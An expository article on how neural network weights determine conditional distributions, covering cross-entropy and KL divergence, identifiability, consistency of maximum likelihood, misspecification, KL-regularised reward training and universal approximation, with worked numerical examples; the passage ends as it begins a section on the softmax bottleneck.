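# Approximating conditional distributions with neural networks, and why different weights can give the same predictions

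## How weights determine a conditional distribution

A neural network is a function with adjustable parameters, which training sets from examples. In most applications, the network takes an input and gives a probability for each possible output. McAllester (2020), in *The Fundamental Equations of Deep Learning*, defines a deep network this way, as a model that uses a vector of parameters to compute the probability of an output y given an input x. Many older statistical models also fit this definition. A normal distribution determines its own parameters, because two normal distributions with different means or variances are never the same. This is not true of most neural networks, in which very different parameters can produce exactly the same probabilities. This redundancy affects how fast networks learn, how similar the insides of two networks with the same predictions must be, and what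 a researcher can infer about how a network works.

### From scores to probabilities

A conditional distribution gives the probability of every output y for each input x. For a spam filter, x is an email and y is 1 for spam and 0 for anything else. Here q(y|x) is the true conditional distribution, which produced the data, and p(y|x,θ) is the model's, where θ stands for all the model's adjustable numbers. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call these numbers parameters and divide them into weights, which the network multiplies by, and biases, which it adds. "Weights" often means both, as it does here.

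The conditional distributions p(y|x,θ) for all allowed values of θ form the parametric family. If the true distribution q is not in this family, the family is misspecified. In that case no weights reproduce q exactly, and training can at best find a member of the family close to q.

A yes/no classifier computes a single unrestricted number z from the input, the logit, and turns it into a probability with the sigmoid function:

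p(y=1|x,θ) = sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

A logit of 0 gives probability 0.5, a logit of 2 gives about 0.88, and a logit of −2 gives about 0.12. With n possible outputs the network computes n logits, and the softmax function takes over:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

Exponentiating makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the results sum to 1. The network can therefore output any real numbers and still produce a valid distribution. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) gives this as the reason for using logits. The sigmoid of z is the probability softmax gives the first of two outcomes when their logits are z and 0.

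Softmax introduces a small redundancy, since the probabilities determine only the differences between logits. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and so do logits of 5, 4 and 3, because adding the same constant to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax fraction by the same factor.

Language models are classifiers of this second kind with tens of thousands of possible outputs. The input is the text so far, and each output is a possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. According to Jurafsky and Martin, these models have from under a billion to many trillions of parameters. In their example, given the context "So long and thanks for", the model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". After "all" is added to the context, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77.

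The chain rule of probability turns these one-step predictions into a probability for a whole text, which is the product of each token's probability given everything before it. The continuation "all the" therefore has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The only other thing needed for a distribution over entire documents is a special token that marks the end.

A typical language model maps the context to one vector, called the embedding, and stores another vector, called the unembedding, for each token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is the inner product of the embedding and that token's unembedding, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. Doubling every embedding and halving every unembedding therefore leaves all the logits unchanged.

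### Cross-entropy, entropy and KL divergence

Training a model requires a number that measures how badly it predicts. The usual choice for a single observation is the log-loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the output that occurred. The log-loss is 0 nats if that probability was 1, about 0.69 nats if it was 0.5, and about 4.6 nats if it was 0.01.

Cross-entropy is the average log-loss when the outputs come from the true distribution. Suppose that among emails with some particular wording 70% are spam, and that the model puts the figure at 60%. Spam turns up with probability 0.7 and costs −ln 0.6; other mail turns up with probability 0.3 and costs −ln 0.4. So

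cross-entropy = −(0.7 × ln 0.6 + 0.3 × ln 0.4) ≈ 0.6325 nats

A model with the correct figure of 0.7 would still pay something, because the label is uncertain even to someone who knows the odds. That unavoidable cost is the entropy of the true distribution:

entropy = −(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3) ≈ 0.6109 nats

The difference, about 0.0216 nats, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the truth to the model. It is the extra average log-loss from predicting with p when the truth is q. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree.

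For any q and p, cross-entropy equals entropy plus KL divergence. The entropy does not depend on the weights θ, so the same weights minimise both the cross-entropy and the KL divergence. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) sets this out for language models. Because the loss includes the entropy, it is a poor measure of a model's quality on its own. A cross-entropy of 0.6325 is nearly perfect if the entropy is 0.6109 but poor if the entropy is 0.1.

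KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. If the true probability is 0.6 and the model's is 0.7, the divergence is 0.0226, and swapping them gives 0.0216. This difference is tiny, but it can be enormous when one distribution gives almost no probability to something that is likely under the other. Aboulalaâ complains that machine-learning texts often leave the direction unstated. In cross-entropy training the true distribution comes first, so a model is penalized heavily for giving low probability to things that do happen.

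When there are many inputs, the KL divergence is an average over them, weighted by how often each input occurs. Errors on an input that never occurs therefore don't affect it, however large they are. For text, the chain rule gives the probability of a passage as a product of token probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the loss on a passage is the sum of the losses on its tokens. The loss on "All the" is 0.82 + 0.26 = 1.08 nats, which is −ln 0.34, where 0.34 is the probability the model assigns to the phrase.

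The cross-entropy against q can't be computed because q is unknown, so training minimises the average log-loss on a finite set of examples. Aboulalaâ therefore distinguishes the true distribution, the distribution of the examples in the corpus, and the model's distribution. A good fit to the corpus is evidence of a good fit to the true distribution, but the first leads to the second as the data grow only under certain conditions, which are a separate subject.

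### The parameter map

The parameter map sends each θ, a list of possibly a trillion numbers, to the conditional distribution p(y|x,θ) it produces. This conditional distribution gives the model's probabilities over y for every possible x.

All the parameter settings that the map sends to the same distribution form an equivalence class. Farrugia-Roberts calls this a functional equivalence class in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, and *Algebra Unveils Deep Learning* (2025) calls it a fibre, a term from geometry. If every class contained a single setting, the map would be one-to-one and the distribution would determine the weights.

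Two settings of the weights belong to the same equivalence class only if they give the same predictions on every input, not just on the training examples. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (Miani, 2026) distinguishes changes to the weights that leave the whole function the same from changes that preserve its values on a finite list of inputs but alter them elsewhere. A model with many more parameters than data always allows the second kind. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) notes that a large network has astronomically many settings that fit its training examples perfectly but disagree wildly on other inputs. More data can distinguish those settings because they belong to different equivalence classes, but no amount of input-output data can distinguish two settings in the same class.

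The training log-loss depends on θ only through the output of the parameter map, because it is computed from the predicted probabilities and the observed labels. The cross-entropy is therefore constant across each equivalence class. (Some training recipes add a penalty on large weights, which does depend on θ directly and can favour some members of a class over others.) Models that make different predictions can also have the same cross-entropy, as do models that predict 0.4 and 0.6 when the truth is a fair coin. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, similarly distinguish transformations of the weights that preserve the function from those that preserve only the loss.

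### A network with two weights

The smallest useful example has one input number x, one hidden value and two weights. The network multiplies x by b to get the hidden value, multiplies that by a to get the logit, and applies the sigmoid:

p(y=1|x) = sigmoid(a·b·x)

Here are three settings (a, b) at the input x = 0.5.

| Setting (a, b) | Hidden value b·x | Logit a·b·x | Probability of y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
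| (2, 3) | 1.5 | 3 | 0.953 |
| (1, 6) | 3 | 3 | 0.953 |
| (−2, −3) | −1.5 | 3 | 0.953 |

The last two columns agree at x = 0.5, and they would agree at any other x, because all three settings have ab = 6 and the weights affect the prediction only through this product. Settings with different products give different predictions at every x except 0, because the sigmoid is strictly increasing. Each equivalence class is therefore the set of all points (a, b) with a given product ab.

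For ab = 6, that set is a hyperbola, as it is for every other nonzero product. Both weights are positive on one branch and negative on the other. Moving along the curve from (2, 3) to (1, 6) never changes the predictions. No such path connects (2, 3) to (−2, −3), because a would have to pass through 0, where the product would be 0.

For ab = 0, the class consists of the a-axis and the b-axis, which cross at the origin. Every setting on them predicts 0.5 for every input. At the origin, the weights can move along either axis without changing the predictions, whereas at a point on a hyperbola they can move only along the curve. A crossing like this is a singularity, and Levine uses the same pair of axes, as the set where a²b² is zero, to introduce the theory of models whose best settings form such shapes. A similar function appears in the example here, since if the truth is a fair coin, the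 KL divergence at input x is approximately a²b²x²/8 when ab is small.

The network has two weights, but the distribution depends only on their product, so a typical equivalence class has dimension one. *Algebra Unveils Deep Learning* also gives the general rule that, for networks whose parameter map is algebraic (built from polynomials), the dimension of the family plus the dimension of a typical class equals the number of parameters. Exceptional classes, such as the crossed lines, can look quite different from neighbouring classes.

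Every point of the hyperbola has the same loss, so the point that training reaches depends on where it starts. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, solved a close relative of this network exactly, with a squared-error loss in place of the cross-entropy. They studied gradient flow, an idealised form of training in which the weights move downhill on the loss in infinitely small steps. With equal learning rates for the two layers, the difference between their squared weights stays constant during training. The same holds for a² − b² in the sigmoid example, because the loss depends only on the product ab. The slope of the loss with respect to a is proportional to b, and the slope with respect to b is proportional to a, with the same factor, so a² and b² change at equal rates. Suppose the true product is 6 and the data are plentiful. A run that starts at (1, 1) ends near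 (2.45, 2.45), while a run from (3, 1) ends near (3.35, 1.79).

### Three questions about what predictions reveal

In the two-weight network, the predictions determine the product ab but not the individual weights. They therefore also determine any fact that depends only on the product, such as whether a and b have the same sign. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if it has the same value at every weight setting that gives the same distribution, so ab is identifiable here but a is not.

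Networks that make the same predictions can have different internal representations, the values that a network computes between input and output. The hidden value in the table is 3x, 6x or −3x depending on the setting. Each is a fixed multiple of the others, so a researcher who knew one could convert it into another. This conversion can fail on the crossed lines. The networks at (0, 5) and (5, 0) both predict 0.5 for every input, but the hidden value is 5x in the first and always 0 in the second, so the input can be recovered only from the first. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, start from the observation that language models with identical next-token distributions can also have different internal representations, and ask which properties they must share.

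A single fixed network may have more than one explanation of how its computation works, even when all its weights and intermediate values are known. Suppose two hidden units always carry the same positive value and the next layer takes the larger of the two. Setting either unit to zero, while leaving the other alone, does not change the output. One researcher could credit the first unit with the behaviour and another the second, and removing the units one at a time would not distinguish between these explanations.

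Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes the weights but only reorders the values in the representation. Even if a model's predictions determined every weight, researchers could disagree about which parts of the model are responsible for those predictions.

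## What cross-entropy training converges to

For a single input, cross-entropy equals entropy plus KL divergence. Averaging over inputs gives the expected loss of a whole model:

L(θ) = Eₓ[entropy of q(·|x)] + Eₓ[KL(q(·|x) ‖ p(·|x,θ))]

Here Eₓ is the average over inputs, and the first term is the conditional entropy, which does not depend on the weights. Stanford's 2016 lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* give the standard proof that a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree. The function −ln is strictly convex, so the average of −ln(p/q) is at least −ln of the average of p/q. That average is at most 1, so the divergence is at least 0, and it equals 0 only if p/q is constant.

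The best achievable predictions are therefore unique wherever there are data. Suppose emails of kind A make up 90% of the data, emails of kind B make up 10%, and emails of kind C never occur. The excess loss is then 0.9 times the divergence on A plus 0.1 times the divergence on B, and it is zero only if the model matches q on both. The loss does not constrain the predictions on C at all. (When inputs vary continuously, the predictions are unique except on a set of inputs with zero probability.)

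The model family can still let data on some inputs constrain predictions on inputs the data don't cover. In the two-weight network sigmoid(a·b·x), data at x = 0.5 alone determine the product ab, and therefore the predictions at every other x. If all the data are at x = 0, they don't constrain the weights, because every setting predicts a probability of 0.5 there. Large networks are far more flexible, and it takes experiments to find out how much separately trained ones disagree on uncovered inputs.

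### The true distribution of text

For a coin or a medical test, q describes a process that exists apart from the data set. What q describes is less obvious for text. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), a set of course notes, assumes that some unknown distribution generates each string in the corpus independently. A string can be a sentence, a paragraph or a document. Developers often cut documents into paragraphs because a model cannot process long documents efficiently, but according to the notes, the model may then fail to learn what makes a longer discourse coherent.

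Aboulalaâ describes a different way of cutting up text, in which developers join a collection of articles such as Wikipedia into one long stream of tokens and divide it into blocks of, say, 4,096 tokens. A long article covers several blocks, while short ones share a block. Blocks from the same article are not independent. The cutting points are arbitrary, and each way of cutting gives a different distribution over training strings.

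The true probability also depends on the choice of texts. Suppose that half the occurrences of "The match ended in a" in a corpus come from British texts and half from American texts, and that the next word is "draw" 90% of the time in the British texts and 20% of the time in the American ones. The true probability of "draw" is then 0.55. If the developers discard three quarters of the British texts, it falls to 0.34. Each value is correct for its own corpus, but there is no single correct value for English in general.

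If a filter keeps each text with probability k(text), the remaining texts have a distribution proportional to q(text)·k(text). A filter that depends only on the input changes how much each input counts in the loss but does not change q(y|x), as long as it keeps some examples of that input. A filter that depends on the output, or on something correlated with it such as nationality, changes the conditional distribution. The "true distribution" that a language model is trained to match is therefore the result of a collection procedure, and a model that matches it perfectly also reproduces the procedure's biases.

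### When more data lead to the truth

Minimising the average log-loss on a finite sample is the same as maximum likelihood estimation, which picks the parameters that give the observed data the highest probability. An estimator is consistent if it approaches the truth as the sample grows. Consistency depends on four conditions: the sample represents q, the family contains q, the family's capacity to fit arbitrary data is limited, and training finds a minimum of the training loss.

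In 1949, Abraham Wald proved the classic theorem that, under certain premises, the maximum likelihood estimate converges with probability 1 to the true parameters θ₀. *Consistency of Maximum Likelihood Estimates* (Wellner, 2001) lists these premises. The observations are independent draws from the member of the family with parameters θ₀. The allowed parameters form a closed and bounded set, and the probability of each observation varies continuously with θ (a slightly weaker condition is enough). For each observation, there is a limit on how much any θ can raise the log-probability above its value under θ₀, and these limits have a finite average. No other θ gives the same distribution as θ₀, which makes θ₀ identifiable. Certain quantities must also be measurable, which is a technical condition.

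To prove this, we consider the parameter settings outside a small ball around θ₀. Each has a lower expected log-likelihood per observation than θ₀, by exactly its KL divergence from the truth. Because this set is closed and bounded, the smallest such shortfall is some positive number δ. A finite number of small regions covers the set, so the law of large numbers applies to all of them at once, and in a large enough sample every setting outside the ball falls short of θ₀ by at least δ/2. The fitted setting maximizes the likelihood over a set that includes θ₀, so it can't fall short of θ₀ and must be inside the ball. Since the ball can be as small as we like, the fitted setting converges to θ₀.

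Neural networks violate the identifiability premise. *Note on the Consistency of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate for Nonidentifiable Distributions* (Redner, 1981) extends Wald's results to families that violate it, with applications to mixture distributions and to clustering with an unknown number of clusters. A mixture is a weighted sum of simpler distributions, and if one component has weight 0, its other parameters can take any value without changing the sum. *Strong Consistency of MLE for Finite Uniform Mixtures* (Tanaka and Takemura, 2005) defines consistency for such families. Let T₀ be the set of all parameters that produce the true distribution. An estimator is consistent if its distance to the nearest point of T₀ goes to zero. Wald's argument still works when a neighbourhood of T₀ replaces the ball.

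In the two-weight network with a true product of 6, T₀ is the part of the hyperbola ab = 6 within any bounds on the weights. With more data, the fitted product approaches 6. The weights could be near (2, 3) after a thousand examples and near (−1, −6) after a million, and the estimator would still be consistent. Only the predictions converge, and only on inputs that the data cover. For a flexible network, T₀ can therefore contain several equivalence classes that give the same predictions on covered inputs but different predictions elsewhere.

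#### The premises in practice

Text blocks are not independent, but laws of large numbers also hold for many kinds of dependent data. The main effect of dependence is that a million blocks carry less information than a million independent ones would. A mismatch between the corpus and later use is a bigger problem, because consistency results weight errors by how often each input occurs in training. If an input is rare in the corpus but common among users, the model's predictions for it can be badly wrong with little effect on the loss.

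There is no reason to expect a finite network to represent the distribution of a text corpus exactly, as the second premise requires. Approximation theorems concern how closely a family of networks can approximate q, which is a weaker property than containing q.

Tanaka and Takemura give a simple case in which the capacity premise fails. The model is a mixture of two uniform distributions, one fixed and one with an adjustable position and width. If the adjustable one shrinks onto a single data point, its density there grows without limit, and so does the likelihood, which therefore has no maximum, whatever the true distribution is. Setting a minimum width restores consistency, even if that minimum shrinks as the sample size n grows, as fast as exp(−nᵈ) for any d between 0 and 1. If it shrinks faster than exp(−n), consistency fails. In one simulation with a shrinking minimum, the best model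 with a narrow spike had a higher log-likelihood than the true model at 500 observations (67.1 against 56.5), but a lower one at 1,000 (104.7 against 117.9) and at 5,000 (199.3 against 582.6).

A classifier can't achieve an infinite likelihood, since no probability exceeds 1, but a large enough network can give probability 1 to every observed label if no two training emails are identical. Its training loss is then 0, even if the entropy of the labels is 0.61 nats, and its loss on new emails can be very large. Consistency theorems usually avoid this by assuming that the family stays fixed while the data grows. Developers tend to enlarge the network along with the data, so theorems about a fixed family don't directly apply.

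The last premise is that training finds a minimum. Kraft and LeCam (1956), in *A Remark on the Roots of the Maximum Likelihood Equation*, noted that Wald was among the few who had proved consistency for the maximum likelihood estimate itself. Most other results concerned suitably chosen roots of the likelihood equations, where the slope of the likelihood is zero. Those results guarantee that a good root exists, but an algorithm that stops at a root may have found a different one. Wald's proof still holds when training only approximately minimises the loss, provided the training loss comes within a margin of the loss at θ₀ that shrinks to zero as the data grow. For large networks, whose loss is not convex, no general theorem guarantees that training gets this close.

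Even when all four premises hold, consistency does not bound the amount of data or computation needed. *PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) raises this problem for a related theory, language generation in the limit. In that theory, a learner sees examples from an unknown language and must produce only new, valid ones after a finite but unspecified time. The paper instead examines how the number of examples and the running time depend on the distribution.

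### When the family does not contain the truth

White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, built on work by Berk and Huber to analyze maximum likelihood without the second premise, that the family contains q. The expected loss still splits into entropy and KL divergence, so maximum likelihood approaches the member of the family nearest to q in KL divergence, which statisticians call the KL projection of q onto the family. The Stanford notes state the theorem for the case where exactly one parameter value attains the minimum.

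The projection can preserve some features of the true distribution. An exponential distribution has a single parameter, its rate, and the maximum likelihood estimate of the rate is 1 divided by the sample mean. The fitted distribution therefore has the correct mean in the limit, even if the data are far from exponential. But its standard deviation always equals its mean, so its spread can be badly wrong. The usual standard error for the rate is then wrong too. If the true standard deviation is twice the mean, the corrected formula in the notes gives a standard error twice as large as the usual one.

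White (1989), in *Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, later reviewed network training from this statistical point of view. A network does not satisfy the uniqueness condition, because redundant weights give it more than one minimiser. Misspecification can add a more serious kind of non-uniqueness, in which the members of the family nearest the truth make different predictions. For example, if the truth is a fair coin and the family contains only the probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, both are equally near. This can't happen if every mixture of two members of the family is also a member, but families of networks generally lack this property. Shalizi, a statistician who reviewed White's later book on the subject, reports that some forms of misspecification prevent consistency, even in the weaker sense of convergence to the best approximation.

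#### A two-peaked truth and a one-peaked model

Which member is nearest depends on the direction of the KL divergence. Suppose y is the sideways position of a car as it passes a tree at position 0, in the middle of a wide road. Half of drivers pass on the left and half on the right, and the true distribution of y is an equal mixture of two normal distributions with means −3 and 3, each with standard deviation 1. The model can produce only a single normal distribution. The table gives both divergences, in nats, for two candidates.

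| Model | KL(truth ‖ model) | KL(model ‖ truth) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 3.16 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Mean 3, standard deviation 1 | 8.31 | 0.69 |

Cross-entropy training minimises the first column. Among normal distributions, the broad model is the exact optimum because it has the same mean and variance as the true distribution. It covers both peaks, but its density is highest at 0, where the tree is, and is about 28 times the true density there. The narrow model does badly because half the data fall near −3, where its density is about six billionths, so each of those observations has a loss of about 19 nats.

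The second column averages over the model's outputs instead of the data. Almost everything the narrow model produces is something real drivers do, so missing the left peak adds only about ln 2. In this direction, the narrow model is close to the best normal distribution, and its mirror image at −3 does equally well. Researchers call the first direction forward KL, or mode-covering, and the second reverse KL, or mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak.

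Something similar can happen in text. Suppose a two-word answer is "New York" or "Los Angeles" with equal probability, and a model has to predict the two words independently. The nearest such model in forward KL matches the correct frequency of each word, so it assigns probability 0.25 each to "New Angeles" and "Los York". Ordinary language models avoid this error by predicting the second word from the first.

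Forward KL is the natural choice for imitation because it averages over the true distribution, which the corpus samples, so training can minimize it without a formula for q(y|x). Reverse KL requires a way to score the model's own outputs against the target, which a corpus doesn't provide.

### Three sources of excess loss

Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, divide the gap between a trained model and the best possible predictions into three parts:

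excess loss = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

The approximation error is the excess loss of the best member of the family. The estimation error comes from minimising the loss on a finite sample instead of the expected loss, and the optimisation error comes from stopping before the training loss reaches its minimum. Bottou and Bousquet define these terms as averages over random training sets, but the same division works for a single run. With log-loss, the total is the expected KL divergence from q to the trained model.

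Suppose the family can't produce a probability above 0.65 for the emails that are spam with probability 0.7. Its best member then has an approximation error of 0.0056 nats. If 60% of these emails in the sample are spam, the training loss is lowest at 0.6, which adds an estimation error of 0.0160. If training starts at 0.5 and stops at 0.55, the optimisation error adds another 0.0256, for a total of 0.0472. The optimisation error can also be negative. A run that started at 0.65 and stopped at 0.62 would do better on new emails than the exact minimum at 0.6, because stopping early kept it from fitting the sample too closely.

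Enlarging the family reduces the approximation error but tends to raise the estimation error, which can be reduced with more data. A looser stopping rule saves time but raises the optimisation error. Bottou and Bousquet call a problem small-scale if it is limited by the number of examples, which leaves enough time to optimise almost perfectly. A large-scale problem is limited by computing time, so it can be better to optimise less accurately and use the time saved to process more examples.

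Stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using one random example at a time, is a poor method for finding an exact minimum. Yet it was among the fastest of the four algorithms compared at reaching a given expected loss, because the amount of computation per step doesn't depend on the size of the training set.

Their analysis assumes a loss with a single minimum and curvature in every direction around it. Networks with redundant weights have directions with no curvature, which also changes how fast the estimation error falls. Their simplest bound on this error is a constant times √(d/n), where d is the number of parameters and n the number of examples. If a developer increases d in proportion to n, the bound stays constant, so a bound based on counting parameters can't explain why large networks succeed.

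### Reward training changes the target

Developers usually train a language model further after it has learned to imitate a corpus. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, each output receives a reward r(x,y), and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. The reward may come from a second model trained to predict human preferences, or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

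If training maximises only the expected reward, the optimum puts all the probability on the highest-scoring output. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and stress that it would happen even with a perfect reward and a complete search. If several outputs tie for the highest reward, any division of the probability among them is optimal, so the best predictions are not unique.

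The common remedy is to subtract a penalty of strength β for moving away from a reference model p_ref, usually the model as it was before reward training. For each input x, training then maximises

E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(p(·|x,θ) ‖ p_ref(·|x))

where the average is over the model's own outputs. Define a target distribution

p*(y|x) = p_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the total that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Writing out the logarithms turns the objective into

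β·ln Z(x) − β·KL(p(·|x,θ) ‖ p*(·|x))

The first term does not depend on the weights, and the second is largest when the model equals p*. The optimal distribution is therefore unique at each input that training covers, although more than one set of weights can produce it. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the formula is the same for human preferences and automatic checks, and only the source of the reward changes. Korbak and colleagues interpret it as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

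Here is the target for three possible outputs at different values of β.

| Output | Reward | Reference | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.002 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.052 |
| C | 2 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.946 |

Even if the reference model matches the data perfectly, the target equals the data distribution only when every possible output has the same reward. Otherwise, a probability of 0.34 for C reflects both how often C follows the input in the data and the reward, with β setting their relative weight, so it is not an estimate of C's frequency in any corpus. Two outputs with equal rewards keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the reference model.

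Filtering would produce the same target. For β = 1, a developer could sample outputs from the reference model, keep every C, 37% of the Bs and 14% of the As, and train on the kept samples with ordinary cross-entropy. Reward training thus changes the target in the same way as a corpus filter that depends on the output. The two methods minimize the divergence in opposite directions, which matters when the family can't reach p* exactly. Cross-entropy on the filtered samples would then spread probability over all the peaks of p*, while reward training may concentrate it on one.

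The direction of the KL penalty also matters. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that with a penalty of β·KL(p_ref ‖ p), the optimum is β·p_ref(y|x)/(λ − r(x,y)), where λ is above the highest reward and is set so that the probabilities sum to 1. In the example with β = 1, this gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.27, 0.25 and 0.48. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared the two penalties on a small Qwen3 model trained for mathematical reasoning. The usual penalty, β·KL(p ‖ p_ref), worked better, probably because the other kept the outputs more varied than was useful for mathematics.

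Papers seem to disagree about how the usual penalty affects diversity. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives every output a nonzero probability if the reference model does, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that current methods remain prone to collapse because they minimise reverse KL. The proof is correct, but it guarantees very little, because a nonzero probability can be tiny. In the last column of the table, for example, A still has a probability of 0.002. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the effect more usefully. It says that maximising expected reward creates the pressure towards collapse and the penalty only opposes it, so the result depends on careful tuning of β.

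## How close the function family and trained models come to the data distribution

The approximation error is the excess loss of the best member of the function family. Under mild conditions, we can make it as small as we like by using a large enough network. How large the network must be and how close trained models come to the data distribution q are harder to determine. For text, we can't measure exactly how close they come, because nobody knows q.

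### Universal approximation

Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, proved a theorem that includes most earlier results of this kind as special cases. It concerns networks with one hidden layer, which compute

f(x) = β₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + βₖσ(wₖ·x + bₖ)

Here k is the number of hidden units, and σ is the activation function, a fixed function that each unit applies to its input. Suppose σ is bounded on every bounded interval and the closure of its set of discontinuities has zero length. Then, by the theorem, these networks can approximate every continuous function if and only if σ is not a polynomial (strictly, no polynomial equals σ almost everywhere). "Approximate" means that for every continuous function g, every closed and bounded set of inputs and every ε > 0, there are a k and weights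 for which f is within ε of g at almost every point of the set.

A polynomial σ fails because a sum of polynomials of degree 3, for example, has degree at most 3. The network also needs the biases b. Without them, a network with σ = sin can produce only functions with f(−x) = −f(x), so it can't approximate the cosine.

When σ is smooth and x is a single number, the main idea of the proof is to build polynomials from hidden units. A network with two hidden units can output [σ((w+h)x + b) − σ(wx + b)]/h. As h shrinks, this approaches the derivative of σ(wx + b) with respect to w. At w = 0, that derivative is x·σ′(b), a multiple of x. Repeating the step k times gives a multiple of xᵏ. If σ is not a polynomial, some b makes that multiple nonzero, so networks can approximate every polynomial, and polynomials can approximate every continuous function on a closed interval. The output weights in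 this construction are 1/h and −1/h, so they become very large as the approximation improves.

The theorem extends to conditional distributions with finitely many outputs. If q(y|x) is positive and continuous in x, then each ln q(y|x) is also continuous, and a network can produce logits that are all within ε of these values. The softmax denominator adds at most another ε of error, so wherever the logits are this close, each log-probability is within 2ε of its true value and the KL divergence is at most 2ε. *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) uses universal approximation in this way to bound the KL divergence of next-token predictions.

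When y is continuous, the network can take a random number as an extra input and output a sample of y. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) proves that several such architectures can approximate a conditional distribution arbitrarily well if some continuous function of x and finitely many random numbers generates it. The example of drivers who pass a tree on the left or the right satisfies this condition, because a continuous function that rises steeply from about −3 to about 3 as the random number passes 0 reproduces both peaks.

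These theorems guarantee that good weights exist for some network size, but they don't give the size or the amount of data needed, and they don't show that training finds the weights. They also cover only a bounded set of inputs, whereas texts can have any length. *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) characterises the distributions over strings of any length that transformers, the standard architecture for language models, can express. In many cases, earlier results on which formal languages a transformer can recognise also apply to these distributions.

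### A convergence rate for class probabilities

Bos and Schmidt-Hieber (2021), in *Convergence rates of deep ReLU networks for multiclass classification*, derived a rate at which a classifier's probabilities approach the true ones. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The n training examples are independent draws, and each input consists of d numbers between 0 and 1.
- The true probability of each of the K classes is a smooth function of the input, with smoothness β. For β = 2, this means roughly that its slope changes at a bounded rate.
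- Small probabilities are uncommon. The chance that a random input gives class k a true probability of t or less is at most C·t^α, for some α between 0 and 1.
- The network has a softmax output and hidden units that compute max(0, z). Its weights lie between −1 and 1, most of them are zero, and its size grows with n at a prescribed rate.
- Training comes close to the lowest training loss that any network of this kind achieves, within a margin that shrinks as fast as the bound itself.

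For large enough n, the expected KL divergence, with a cap explained below, is then at most a constant times

n^(−(1+α)β / ((1+α)β + d))

apart from logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the number of classes. With α = 1 and β = 2, the exponent is −4/(4+d). For d = 4, four times as much data halves the bound. For d = 100, halving it takes 2²⁶, or about 67 million, times as much data. The required network size also grows quickly. In their construction with β = 2 and d = 10, reducing the error in the probabilities tenfold takes about 100,000 times as many weights. Networks succeed on images with thousands of input numbers, so real targets must have more structure than smoothness. One candidate is that they are compositions of simpler functions of a few variables each, and Bos and Schmidt-Hieber note that this would give similar theorems with much faster rates.

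Bos and Schmidt-Hieber cap the log-ratio of true to predicted probability because the expected KL divergence can otherwise be infinite. Suppose x is uniform between 0 and 1, every label is a fair coin flip, and the family includes a function that gives class 1 probability 0 for x below 1/3 and probability 1 for x above 2/3. With probability (1/3)ⁿ, all n training examples fall in these two regions and have the labels that the function predicts. The function then has zero training loss, so it is a maximum likelihood estimate, but its expected loss on new data is infinite. For ten examples, the probability of this is only 1 in 59,049, but any positive probability makes the expected KL divergence infinite.

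Text is a different problem because sequences of tokens have no obvious notion of smoothness. Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, start from the r-gram model, which estimates the next token's probabilities by counting what followed the last r tokens elsewhere in a document. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens there are 900 million possible pairs, so almost every pair is missing from any one document. If each document has its own context function and nothing is known about these functions, no method achieves a better rate than counting.

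Kong and colleagues assume that each next-token logit is the sum of a part common to all documents and a part specific to the document, both smooth functions of token vectors. They prove an error bound for transformers trained on such data. The assumption is a simplification because it gives every token a non-negligible probability, while in real text most tokens are nearly impossible at any given point. Different choices of the two parts can produce the same distribution, just as different network weights can.

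### The softmax bottleneck

Universal approximation assumes that the network can produce any logits. A language model's logits are inner products of embeddings and unembeddings, which limits the logits it can produce, however much computation the earlier layers do. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) derives this limit by treating a language as a matrix.

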